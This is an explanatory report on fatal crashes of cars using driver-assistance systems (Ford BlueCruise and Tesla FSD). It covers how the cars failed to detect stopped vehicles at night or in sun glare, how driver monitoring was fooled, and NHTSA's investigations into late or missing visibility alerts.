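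Braking too late to prevent a crash can still save lives. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking as hard as it could 146 feet (45 metres) away. In crash records that Doecke and colleagues analysed, the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76 per cent at 74 mph and less than 1 per cent at 39 mph. Delaying braking until detection is certain loses much of this benefit, which is one reason a new federal standard will require emergency braking to activate at such speeds even if it can't prevent the collision.

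### San Antonio, Texas, February 24

At 9:48 p.m., a Mach-E was heading east in the centre lane of Interstate 10. Its driver was following directions to a charging station. A 1999 Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. The Mach-E hit it from behind at 74.7 mph, about 5 mph over the limit. The Honda overturned and its driver died.

The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for the last 1,300 feet (almost 400 metres), or 12 seconds at the Mach-E's speed. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. Police video shows a hazard light still flashing after the crash, and a stretched filament in one bulb suggests that it was glowing at impact. Even so, the Mach-E's driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

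Shortly before the collision, another motorist came upon the Honda and changed lanes quickly to avoid it. She saw the collision in her mirror, by her estimates 5 to 15 seconds later. Because of that gap, the NTSB ruled out a cut-out.

Investigators never found out why the Honda had stopped. Its driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.326 grams per decilitre, about four times the Texas legal limit for driving. Drinking may have been the reason, since a level that high can make an occasional drinker lose consciousness.

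Investigators also have very little evidence of what the Mach-E detected. The module that stores camera images and sensor detections recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the module had lost power, although the car's hazard lights were flashing when police arrived. Other modules showed only that emergency braking was available and that the car never requested it. The NTSB listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. The surviving data can't show whether the camera missed the Honda or the software detected it with too little confidence to brake.

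### Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, March 3

Much better data are available for the second crash. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of Interstate 95, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. At 3:16 a.m., a Mach-E hit the Elantra at about 72 mph, killing the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out.

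A Hyundai Genesis was travelling ahead of the Mach-E in the same lane. The Genesis driver swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the roadside barriers shortly before the main crash.

The Mach-E's BlueCruise module saved data every fifth of a second for the last two seconds before impact. In the table below, the middle column shows the approximate distance to the Elantra, calculated from the Mach-E's speed, and the right-hand column shows the vehicle ahead according to the combined camera and radar data.

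| Seconds before impact | Distance to the Elantra | Vehicle recorded ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 64 m | Moving, 71 m ahead, 4.65 m to the right |
| 1.8 | 57 m | Moving, 71 m ahead, 5.05 m to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | 51 m, falling to 19 m | None |
| 0.4 | 13 m | Stationary, 15 m ahead |
| 0.2 | 6 m | Stationary, 8 m ahead |
| 0 | 0 m | Stationary, at the point of impact |

The moving vehicle was probably the Genesis, which by then was in the next lane and just past the Elantra. For the next second or so, the module recorded no vehicle ahead, although the Mach-E was heading straight for the Elantra at 32 metres per second. The Elantra first appears in the data 0.4 seconds before impact, at a recorded distance of 15 metres.

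A car braking hard from 71 mph needs about 72 metres to stop, or 88 metres if the system takes half a second to respond. Even if the Mach-E had braked fully the instant the Elantra appeared in the data, it would have hit the Elantra at about 64 mph.

The Ford did not brake. The system rates its confidence in a detection from 0 to 5 and needs a 5 for emergency braking. Its confidence in its detection of the Elantra was 0, even at impact. It was also 0 for the Genesis, so a rating of 0 doesn't mean that the sensors had picked up nothing. A collision warning requires less confidence, and the car requested one in the last fifth of a second before impact. Nobody knows whether the warning sounded, but it would have come too late to help.

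The camera's threat detection never registered a hazard. The NTSB therefore thinks that the late detection most likely came from radar, and that radar alone may not have been enough to trigger emergency braking. The software that checks the camera for blockages reported normal values throughout, so the car had no detected camera fault to warn the driver about.

The module also stored a low-resolution image (160 by 120 pixels) every second. The image from two seconds before impact shows only lights or reflectors in the distance. The next, from one second before, shows the Elantra about 30 metres away with what looks like a person beside it. The camera had therefore captured the stopped car by then, but the software failed to recognise it. Even if the system had begun to respond at that point, it would only have reduced the impact speed to about 63 mph.

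The Mach-E would have had to start responding about 2.8 seconds before impact to stop in time, but the recording begins at 2.0 seconds. No image or sensor reading survives from when the car could still have avoided the crash. The module also records only the vehicle it identifies as ahead in the same lane, so the car may have had weaker detections of the Elantra that it did not save.

The Mach-E probably would not have braked automatically for the person standing beside the Elantra either. According to the manual, the car stops detecting pedestrians above a certain speed, and it was travelling more than 20 mph faster than that.

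### How both drivers passed as attentive

In both crashes, the driver-monitoring camera classified the driver as attentive for the last five seconds.

BlueCruise warns a driver who has looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. If the driver still doesn't look up, the warnings become more urgent, and eventually the car slows down. But a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds resets the timer.

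In the last five seconds before the San Antonio collision, the driver looked at the central screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. He spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen, but none of those glances came close to the limit. The system's confidence that he was attentive ranged from medium to high.

He had also received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each after at least five seconds of looking away. At the second warning, the Honda was in view about 267 metres ahead, nearly three times the distance the Mach-E needed to stop. He evidently looked up, because the system did not move on to a more urgent warning. But a stopped car is hard to distinguish from a moving one at that distance. The NTSB considered the growth of the Honda's image the main clue that it was not moving, and the image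 grows by only about 5 per cent during a 0.4-second glance.

People are also worse at spotting hazards they don't expect. In a laboratory experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, which the NTSB cites, participants watched very short clips of road scenes and missed 57 per cent of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1 per cent of the scenes contained a hazard. A driver who glances up from a screen on a quiet highway at night similarly gets only a brief look at a road where hazards are rare.

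Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, has a stricter monitoring rule. It expects a warning after the driver looks away for three seconds, or for a total of ten seconds within any thirty. A two-second look at the road resets the count. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 seconds in about the last half-minute before the crash, including one look away that began slightly earlier. The European rule might have triggered a warning, unless he looked at the road for two seconds in between.

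The Philadelphia driver's gaze pointed forward for all five seconds, and the system classified her as attentive with high confidence. An image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, but investigators could not examine the phone itself to see whether she was using an app.

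Investigators tested whether the system would have detected a phone held above the steering wheel. They put a man of similar height to the driver in another 2022 Mach-E and matched his position to the driver's. Whenever he looked at a phone held there, upright or sideways, the system recorded him as looking through the windscreen. The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it can't detect anything between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

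The Philadelphia driver was also drunk, which the camera was not designed to detect. Ford has a separate feature that checks a driver's steering for signs of drowsiness and reduced alertness, but it is unavailable during hands-free driving.

The NTSB concluded that both drivers relied too heavily on the automation. The case is stronger for the San Antonio driver, who had owned the car since new, had driven it almost 12,000 miles and understood how BlueCruise worked, yet went back to the screen after two warnings. It is harder to tell how much BlueCruise changed the behaviour of the Philadelphia driver, who might have used a phone after drinking in any car. Broader evidence comes from a survey by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, cited by the NTSB, in which owners of cars from three makers said they were more likely to do other things while using partial automation and thought it safer to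 do so than when driving themselves.

### Distraction, alcohol, speed, a cut-out and darkness

In both cases, the NTSB gave the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause. For San Antonio, it attributed the failure to distraction, probably by the navigation screen. Police found no sign that the Mach-E's driver was intoxicated.

For the Philadelphia crash, it cited the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and her probable phone use. It estimated from a hospital test taken about three and a half hours later that her blood alcohol had been 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash. Pennsylvania presumes impairment at 0.08. Alcohol helps explain why she did not brake, but it does not explain the car's failure to brake.

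Driving at the posted limit of 45 mph would have given both the driver and the car a better chance of avoiding the crash. Hard braking from 45 mph takes about 39 metres, including the half-second delay, compared with 88 metres from 71 mph. The bend in the road allowed a clear view of at least 160 metres, which is nearly eight seconds of travel at 45 mph but only five at 71. At 45 mph the car would have been below the cut-off speed, so its cruise control could have responded to the Elantra. The NTSB judged that emergency braking and collision warnings would also have been more likely to help at 45 mph, because the Mach-E had done well in official tests around that speed.

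Ford's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control might have kept the speed down. It detects speed-limit signs with the forward camera, combines them with map data and adjusts the car's speed. But drivers could use BlueCruise without it, or set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. It was apparently off in Philadelphia, since it would have held the car to 65 mph at most. The NTSB listed Ford's failure to integrate this feature properly with BlueCruise as a contributing factor. It has asked Ford to choose speed tolerances that better suit the road and the system's abilities, and to require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is active.

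The Philadelphia crash may also have been a cut-out. The recording is too short for the NTSB to determine when the Genesis changed lanes, but the data give rough limits. Two seconds before impact, the Genesis was about 7 metres beyond the back of the Elantra and moving at about 49 mph, so it had reached the back of the Elantra about a third of a second earlier and must have left the lane by then. The Mach-E had a clear view of the Elantra for at least 2.3 seconds and, because of the bend, perhaps no more than five.

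The 2.8 seconds the car needed to stop fall within that range. If the view opened at least that long before impact, the car had time to stop. If it opened at the latest point in the range, even a car that responded perfectly would have hit the Elantra, though at about 32 mph instead of 72. Either way, the Genesis doesn't explain why the Elantra didn't appear in the data until 0.4 seconds before impact.

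Darkness is the hardest cause to isolate. The San Antonio road was lit, while the Philadelphia crash happened between two street lamps, with little direct light. In both places the stopped car's rear lights were probably on, and in Philadelphia a passing driver reported flashing hazard lights, so the manual's warning about unlit vehicles at night doesn't fit either crash well. Ford included darkness among the conditions that reduce the system's confidence. But neither investigation compared the same scene by day and by night, so the evidence doesn't show whether either car would have braked in daylight.

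The NTSB listed the failure of the car's systems to detect and respond to the stationary car as a contributing factor in the San Antonio crash but not in the Philadelphia crash. Almost no sensor data survived from San Antonio, while the Philadelphia data show a very late detection. The NTSB doesn't explain why it treated the two crashes differently, but it may have given more weight in Philadelphia to the speeding and to the shorter time the Elantra was visible.

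### Two crashes without sun glare

The sun was well below the horizon during both crashes, so sun glare did not contribute to either. Glare from oncoming headlights is also unlikely in the Philadelphia crash, because the central barrier had vertical blades to block it.

A car travelling at highway speed with a working camera and radar can therefore fail to brake for a stopped vehicle even without sun glare. A lens hood, a better coating or a cleaner windscreen would probably not have prevented these crashes.

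Ford's cut-off also makes crashes in low sun harder to interpret because it applies in any light. At 70 mph, cruise control would not slow a Mach-E for a stopped car even if the camera had a perfect view. To attribute such a crash to glare, investigators would have to show that emergency braking, which has no such cut-off, would have worked on the same road in better light.

### NHTSA's investigation

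NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24012, in April 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA25001, in January 2025. The investigation covers an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024. For comparison, NHTSA also asked about other Ford and Lincoln models with partial driving automation, most of which have a hands-on system called Lane Centering Assist. Ford counted about 2.54 million vehicles in all.

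Across that whole group, NHTSA found 32 crashes and 2,004 reports that did not involve a crash. The 32 crashes were not all like the ones in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Besides those two, NHTSA identified four in which a Ford hit a stopped or slow vehicle, or another stationary object, in its lane. Two involved Mach-Es with BlueCruise, and two involved models with Lane Centering Assist.

The non-crash reports may be more informative about what drivers expected. NHTSA noticed a pattern of complaints that cruise control had failed to detect or respond to a stopped or slow vehicle ahead. Owners often described this as unexpected, and either they or the emergency braking system had to brake hard to avoid a collision. Complaints can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that many drivers had not understood the system's limits.

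NHTSA's opening document describes the difficulty of detecting stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night as an apparent factor in the crashes and in similar near misses, but it does not call the design a defect. The agency planned to test vehicles and examine whether drivers can respond when the system can't handle a situation.

In June 2025, NHTSA sent Ford a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025). The agency asked for the engineering justification for any speed thresholds that restrict braking, and how surrounding light, tail lights and flashing hazard lights affect the system's performance. It also asked whether BlueCruise limits or changes its operation in low light or when the car is driving into direct sunlight. NHTSA did not appear to have closed the investigation by December 2026, and no resulting recall had appeared by then.

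## The Rimrock crash, 2023: a pedestrian killed in low sun

Both Ford crashes happened after dark. Three months before the first, a Tesla Model Y heading into low sun hit a stopped Toyota 4Runner on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, about 100 miles north of Phoenix. The crash killed Johna Story, 71, who had got out to help direct traffic around an earlier collision.

Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA as one involving Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD is partial driving automation, so the driver still had to watch the road. FSD relies exclusively on cameras, with no radar as a backup, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). According to Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal 'Full Self-Driving' pedestrian crash*, this was the first known pedestrian death tied to FSD. The crash was also one of four that led NHTSA to open an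 investigation in October 2024.

### Two collisions in the same glare

The Arizona Department of Public Safety described the crash in a statement reported by Krisher (2024) in *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*. Just after 5 p.m. on November 27, 2023, two vehicles collided and blocked the left lane. The 4Runner stopped, and two people got out to help control traffic. A red Model Y then hit the 4Runner and Story, who died at the scene. Raul Garcia, a spokesman for the department, said that sun glare had contributed to both collisions.

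NHTSA dates the crash to November 28, most likely because of a time zone difference. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* reports that Tesla logs crash times in Coordinated Universal Time, which is seven hours ahead of Arizona, so 5 p.m. in Rimrock is midnight at the start of the next day. If so, the reported date is wrong, because NHTSA's definitions for these reports call for local time. The discrepancy doesn't affect the glare, since the sun is in almost the same place at 5 p.m. on either date.

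### What the video shows

Arizona police downloaded video from the Tesla, and Bloomberg obtained it and published it in June 2025. The published descriptions give the order of events but no times, so a true second-by-second account isn't possible. Put together, they give roughly this sequence:

1. The Tesla travels at a steady 65 mph. Vehicles are standing on the right shoulder, many with their hazard lights flashing.
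2. A car in the right lane slows down.
3. The Tesla rounds a bend, and the setting sun hides the road ahead.
4. A person to the left of the fast lane waves frantically at the traffic.
5. The Tesla veers left, then right.
6. It hits the 4Runner, which is black and stands partly in the fast lane with its doors open, and Story, who is beside it.

The order of the first three steps is uncertain. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Robotaxi Service Begins Next Week In Austin* (2025) describes the hazard lights first and the blinding sun after the bend. Carscoops describes the parked vehicles and the slowing car as visible when the road was already impossible to see. If CleanTechnica's order is right, the camera had a usable view of the warning signs before the glare began. If Carscoops's is right, the warning signs were at the edges of a washed-out picture, though a person watching the video can still pick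 them out.

Neither the car nor the driver appears to have slowed. Sherwood News' *Ahead of Tesla's robotaxi launch, video from a fatal full self-driving accident* reports that human drivers saw the signals and slowed, while the Tesla continued at 65 mph. Wilkins, in *Terrifying Footage Shows Self-Driving Tesla Get Confused by the Sun*, writes that the car veered left in response to the waving man but did not slow down. However, braking in the last fraction of a second might not be obvious on video, and the speed at impact is not public.

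It is also unclear whether the car or the driver was steering. Wilkins attributes the swerve to the car, while Carscoops attributes it to the driver and notes that the police report doesn't mention automation. Tesla's report to NHTSA doesn't resolve this. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a system counts as engaged if it was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash. At 65 mph a car covers 870 metres in 30 seconds, so FSD could have been driving when the car passed the hazard lights, and the driver could have taken the wheel at the end. If he did, the swerve was his reaction to an obstacle he saw too late.

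### Where the sun was

The sun's height above the horizon, h, follows from the place, the date and the time:

sin h = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos H

Here φ is the latitude, about 34.65° for Rimrock. The declination, δ, is the sun's angle north or south of the equator, about −21.2° that evening. The hour angle, H, is how far the sun has moved past its noon position, at 15° an hour. At 5 p.m. clock time in Rimrock, solar time was about 4:45, so H was about 71.3°.

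The formula gives 2.3 degrees. The atmosphere bends light and makes the sun look slightly higher, so it would have appeared about 2.5 degrees up at 5:00 and 1.5 degrees at 5:07. Sunset on a flat horizon was about ten minutes later. The sun's compass direction was about 243 degrees, or west-southwest.

The sun's angle to the road is harder to determine because the published accounts don't give the car's exact location or heading. Interstate 17 runs roughly north to south between Flagstaff and Phoenix. A northbound driver would have had the sun behind them, so the Tesla was almost certainly going south on a stretch that bends towards the west. This fits CleanTechnica's description of the traffic as heading west.

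The exact heading matters a lot. The table below uses Holladay's formula for the veil of stray light in the human eye, with the sun assumed to be two degrees above the horizon and to deliver 5,000 lux. That is an eighth of the amount used earlier for a sun at ten degrees, because light from so near the horizon crosses much more air. The assumed luminances are 100 cd/m² for the road and 50 cd/m² for the shaded back of the black 4Runner, which give a contrast of −0.5 without glare.

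| Sun's direction from the road | Total angle to the sun | Veil (cd/m²) | Contrast of the 4Runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 2° | 12,500 | −0.004 |
| 5° to one side | 5.4° | 1,700 | −0.03 |
| 10° to one side | 10.2° | 480 | −0.09 |
| 20° to one side | 20.1° | 120 | −0.22 |

By Toet and Alferdinck's contrast threshold of about 0.05, a driver would easily have seen the 4Runner with the sun 20 degrees to one side but would probably have missed it with the sun within five degrees. A sun visor would have helped little because its edge would have had to be within two degrees of the point where the road met the horizon.

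The bend could have taken the driver from one case to the other within seconds. On a curve with a 600-metre radius, which is plausible for a fast road, a car at 65 mph turns through 15 degrees in a little over five seconds.

A forward camera scatters light differently from an eye, so the contrasts in the table don't carry over exactly, but it has much the same problem. With the sun this low and nearly straight ahead, it is inside the picture, where a lens hood can't block it. In images from the dashcam-like camera that Alam and colleagues used, the sun would be only about 30 pixels above the roof of an SUV 75 metres away. Tesla's cameras have different lenses, so this number is only a guide. Under the table's assumptions, the sun would be about 1.5 million times as bright as the back of the 4Runner, so an exposure long enough to show the 4Runner clearly would saturate the pixels around the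 sun.

Glare is therefore a credible explanation for a late detection of the 4Runner, more so than in any of the Tesla or Ford crashes described so far, but it is a much weaker explanation for the Tesla's speed.

### Blinded, or too fast for what could be seen

Garcia told the Associated Press that the crash happened because the sun was in the driver's eyes, and that police did not charge the driver for this reason. The driver's statement is consistent with that. He wrote that cars had stopped in front of him and that by the time he saw them he had "no place to go to avoid them". The earlier collision also supports this explanation, since it suggests that the glare was bad enough to make someone else crash on the same road minutes before.

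In *NHTSA's investigation into Tesla "full self-driving" has link to Arizona*, a blogger on Arizona cycling law calls the glare "more an excuse than anything else", because a driver who can't see, whether a person or a machine, must slow down enough to avoid whatever may be in front. The blogger cites Arizona's basic speed law and adds that the state's crash record lists "speed too fast for conditions" against the Tesla's driver. This doesn't necessarily contradict the police, who can record a driver's speed as a factor without thinking it merits a charge.

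The principle is easy to put into numbers. A driver is safe from stationary obstacles only if the car can stop within the distance that is visible:

v × t + v² / (2a) ≤ d

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time, a the deceleration and d the visible distance. At 65 mph, an automated system that reacts in half a second needs about 75 metres to stop, while a human driver who reacts in a second and a half needs about 104. If glare cuts the visible distance to 40 metres, the highest safe speed falls to about 45 mph for the system and 34 mph for the driver. At 20 metres, it falls to about 30 mph for the system and 21 mph for the driver.

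Sudden braking on an interstate is dangerous, particularly when the drivers behind are looking into the same sun, but a car can slow gradually with its hazard lights on. At a gentle 3 metres per second every second, it would be down to about 31 mph after five seconds. Even a smaller reduction would have given Story more time to move and made the impact less severe.

A more difficult problem is detecting when glare has blinded the system. A detector that finds nothing gives the same output whether the lane is empty or glare has hidden what is in it. Unless separate software checks the quality of the image, a blinded system will hold its set speed. A dazzled person notices the glare, which is a reason to hold the driver at Rimrock partly responsible, although automation may also have made it easier for him to do nothing. To slow down with FSD on, he would have had to interrupt a system that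 seemed to be working, instead of just easing off the accelerator.

The other road users provide stronger evidence against the glare defence. A driver could tell that something was wrong without seeing the 4Runner, because vehicles on the shoulder had their hazard lights flashing, a car was slowing in the next lane and a man was waving. A cautious driver would have slowed down at the first of these signs. Whether software reacts to them depends partly on its training and design. A single broken-down car on the shoulder is common and usually harmless, and a system that slowed for every one would be tiresome. But a row of them beside slowing traffic is much rarer, and it is reasonable to expect a highway driving system to treat it as a warning.

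### Tesla's defence and the settlement

Tesla does not appear to have given a public account of this crash. It did not answer Bloomberg's questions before the video came out. Krisher reports that Tesla generally says the system cannot drive itself and that human drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. Under that position, the Rimrock driver was responsible for slowing down when the sun hid the road.

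Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has also disputed that glare is a problem for the cameras, saying on an earnings call in April 2025 that "it does not blind the camera". He said the picture people see looks washed out because an image signal processor has converted the sensor's readings into a viewable image. Tesla's software, he said, bypasses that step and uses the photon counts directly, so "you can drive pretty much straight at the sun". Sam Abuelsamid, a former vehicle-development engineer, objected, telling Bloomberg that the signal has to go through some kind of image processor eventually.

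Musk has a point that converting raw readings for display can discard detail. The software at Rimrock may therefore have received more detail than the published video shows, which would strengthen the case for blaming the software. But direct photon counting can't remove light that has already scattered in the windscreen and the lens, or recover detail from a saturated pixel. Musk also said only that the change was made "some time ago", so it is unclear whether the car in this crash had it.

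Story's daughter sued both Tesla and the driver. TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that the case had settled by mid-2026 on undisclosed terms. The settlement is not evidence of fault, but it means that no trial will bring out the car's data, as one did in Florida. Electrek reports that an independent researcher in that case recovered Autopilot crash records that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

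### What the software detected

Nobody has published what FSD detected at Rimrock or whether it warned the driver. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, seven months after it happened. According to Electrek, Tesla withholds the narrative and software version from nearly all its crash reports as confidential business information.

In *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA told Tesla to list, for each crash, including Rimrock, how many alerts about poor visibility the car had produced during the drive, whether the driver could see or hear them, and how long before the crash the last one came. It also asked for the speed at impact, the car's logs and any video. Tesla's answers about Rimrock are not public. NHTSA has since written that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before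 the crash, but it has not given separate findings for Rimrock.

The earlier a person can pick out the 4Runner in the raw images, the less glare probably contributed to the crash. The timing of any alert matters just as much for judging the driver. Ten seconds' notice would have given him almost 300 metres to slow down, while an alert in the final second would have been useless.

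## The US investigation of Tesla's warnings for poor visibility

NHTSA opened its investigation on October 17, 2024, after four crashes, including the one at Rimrock, in which a Tesla on FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog, airborne dust or something similar. The preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covered an estimated 2,410,002 cars. On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering nine crashes and an estimated 3,203,754 cars. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*.

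The larger number of cars includes the 2025 and 2026 model years, which NHTSA had added, and counts every car of the listed models equipped with FSD, whether or not anything has gone wrong with it. The five additional crashes left the totals at one death and one injury. NHTSA has not published how many of the nine crashes involved glare rather than fog or dust.

### From reacting to warning

In October 2024, NHTSA was investigating a failure of FSD's "system engineering controls to react appropriately to reduced roadway visibility conditions". That description would have covered a car that drove into blinding sun at 65 mph without slowing, even if it had warned the driver. By March 2026, NHTSA had narrowed the alleged defect to a failure of FSD's degradation detection system "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately" in reduced roadway visibility.

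Under the newer wording, the software can fail either by not detecting that visibility is too poor for the cameras, or by detecting it and still not giving the driver a useful warning. The wording doesn't address whether a car with only cameras should be able to detect a stopped vehicle in glare, or whether it should slow down by itself when it can't. NHTSA has not explained the change. A software update might fix the narrower defect, while the broader one might have required different sensors.

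In May 2025, NHTSA extended its questions to the paid robotaxi service that Tesla was planning in Austin, Texas, and asked how those cars would react to poor visibility (Shepardson, 2025). A warning is only useful if someone is there to act on it, so a driverless car that detects glare has to slow down or stop on its own.

NHTSA counts visibility as poor only when the car cannot correct for the conditions. It notes that wipers can clear ordinary rain, headlights can light a dark road, and the camera can adjust its exposure for a bright light. Glare therefore counts when adjusting the exposure is not enough, as when the sun saturates the part of the image that matters. Ordinary darkness, like that in the two fatal Ford crashes, would probably not count.

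### Late alerts and lost vehicles

Tesla developed its degradation detection system when it began to stop using radar in mid-2021 and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. In the crashes that NHTSA had reviewed by March 2026, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

An alert at that point is almost useless. To stop from 65 mph, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs the alert at least 3.6 seconds before impact. Someone who has been looking at a phone needs more time, because they first have to work out what is wrong.

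Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD again gave a late alert or none. In each crash, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it. NHTSA doesn't say how many of these crashes there were or how many of the vehicles ahead were stationary.

The two failures may well have a common cause, because the obstacle detector and the degradation detector depend on the same cameras. A washed-out image in which a stopped car has vanished can look much like an image of an empty road under a bright sky, and software that confuses the two will report neither the car nor the glare. If each detector failed in a tenth of glare scenes, both would then fail together in much more than one scene in a hundred, which is the rate expected if the failures were independent.

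Crashes alone can't show how often Tesla's warnings fail. When an alert comes in time and the driver takes over, there is usually no crash for NHTSA to review, so most of the crashes it reviews will involve late or missing alerts even if the system usually works. To estimate how often the system fails, the agency would need to know how often Teslas on FSD encounter poor visibility and how often they then give a timely alert. It has since asked Tesla for monthly FSD mileage from July 2024 onwards, which would help, although mileage alone doesn't show how much of the driving was into the sun.

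### An update that might have affected three crashes

Tesla reported the Rimrock crash to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. The crash probably prompted the update, since NHTSA refers to updates that Tesla made in response to known crashes. In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released this update or which cars had it.

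NHTSA wrote that, according to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes had it been installed at the time. Newsday (2026) went further, reporting that Tesla had told regulators the three crashes would not have happened with the new software. NHTSA's wording supports a much weaker claim, since an earlier alert affects a crash even if the driver ignores it or brakes too late to avoid a collision.

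Even on the most generous reading, the update would have made no difference in six of the nine. NHTSA does not say why. The new software might still have missed the glare or dust, or detected it too late, or Tesla might not have had enough data to tell. NHTSA evidently does not consider the problem solved, because it says its concern covers the system "both as originally deployed and later updated".

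The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting over part of the period. The agency is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

Crashes in glare are especially easy to undercount. If the software doesn't detect that the sun has blinded the cameras, it won't record poor visibility, and a search of Tesla's data for drives with degraded visibility will miss the failures under investigation. The agency seems to have recognized this problem. Its 2024 definition of a relevant crash covered conditions that the car had detected or a customer had alleged, and in 2026 it added conditions identified in a later assessment of the crash. The agency also began requiring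 that FSD had been on at some point in the 15 seconds before the crash, rather than the 30 seconds before, which might exclude a few cases in which the driver had taken over earlier.

### Why so many alerts can be false

Detecting a degraded camera view is a classification problem. Tesla has not published how its system works, but such software typically uses camera images to score the view at each moment, say from 0 for clear to 1 for useless. If the score passes a threshold, the system treats the view as degraded and alerts the driver. It can err by alerting the driver when the view is clear (a false positive) or by failing to alert when the view is degraded (a false negative).

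Suppose, using invented numbers, that the view is degraded in 1 per cent of driving minutes, and that the detector catches 90 per cent of those minutes and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the clear ones. In 10,000 minutes of driving, or about 167 hours, the detector catches 90 of the 100 degraded minutes and raises 99 false alarms in the 9,900 clear ones. Of the 189 alerts, 99 are false, or 52 per cent.

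In general, if p is the share of driving time with a degraded view, s the share of degraded minutes the detector catches and f the share of clear minutes in which it raises a false alarm, then

share of alerts that are false = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + sp]

The result depends heavily on p. For someone who commutes into a low winter sun, 20 per cent of the minutes might be degraded. The same detector would then give 1,800 correct alerts and 80 false ones in 10,000 minutes, so only about 4 per cent of its alerts would be false. A car can calculate where the sun is from the time, its position and its heading. It could use a lower threshold when driving towards a low sun, and a higher one at noon, without annoying the driver much more. Fog and dust are harder to predict.

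Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The table below compares three settings of a hypothetical detector over the same 10,000 minutes, 100 of which have a degraded view.

| Threshold | Degraded minutes caught | Degraded minutes missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 2 | 495 | 83% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 99 | 52% |
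| High | 60 | 40 | 10 | 14% |

At the low setting, the driver gets a false alarm about every 20 minutes and will soon stop paying attention to the alarms. The high setting is much less annoying, but the car gives no warning in 40 of the 100 minutes when the driver most needs one. To keep catching 90 of those minutes while cutting false alerts to a tenth of all alerts, the detector could raise a false alarm in only about one of every 1,000 clear minutes. No threshold on this detector achieves that, so it would take a better detector.

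A higher threshold also delays the alerts that do come, so a system can detect nearly every degraded stretch of road and still warn too late. Suppose a car rounds a bend into the sun and the score rises evenly from 0 to 1 over four seconds. With a threshold of 0.5 the alert comes after two seconds, and with a threshold of 0.9 it comes after 3.6, by which time the car has gone another 46 metres at 65 mph. To keep a flash of sun between two trees from setting off an alert, designers may also require a high score in several frames in a row, which adds more delay.

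### False braking and a quieter alert

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The requests are a good guide to what the investigators suspect, but they are not findings, and most would make sense even if Tesla had done nothing wrong.

One of NHTSA's requests covers the trade-off in the table. Tesla has to list every change since April 1, 2023, that was meant to reduce false detections in poor visibility and the braking or slowing they cause. For each change, it has to state the method, such as adjusting a threshold or adding training data, and give the counts of correct and incorrect results. It also has to describe any trade-offs it observed, including changes in the number of missed detections.

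Tesla had good reasons to reduce false braking, but no public information shows how it did so. More or better training data can reduce both false braking and misses. A higher threshold alone reduces false braking but increases misses, some of which could be stopped cars in glare.

The agency states that a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks why Tesla made these changes and what studies or tests the company had done on drivers' ability to recognise that they need to intervene.

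If more than half of the alerts were false, as in the example, that would be a reason to make them milder. Drivers who get a red warning with a chime every hour or two, usually for no visible reason, learn to ignore such warnings, including those about an imminent collision. If the first alert is mild, the system can also give a stronger one when visibility gets worse.

But removing the sound does the most harm to distracted drivers, who most need the alert. A driver looking at a phone will notice neither the glare nor a silent yellow message on the screen, and a chime might be the only thing that makes them look up. Drivers who are watching the road will often notice the glare anyway, though not always how badly it affects the cameras. Tesla could have kept the chime for high scores and shown a silent message for low ones. The change did not necessarily affect when the system gives an alert,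 and NHTSA has not said whether the change contributed to any of the nine crashes.

### Training data, error counts and distances

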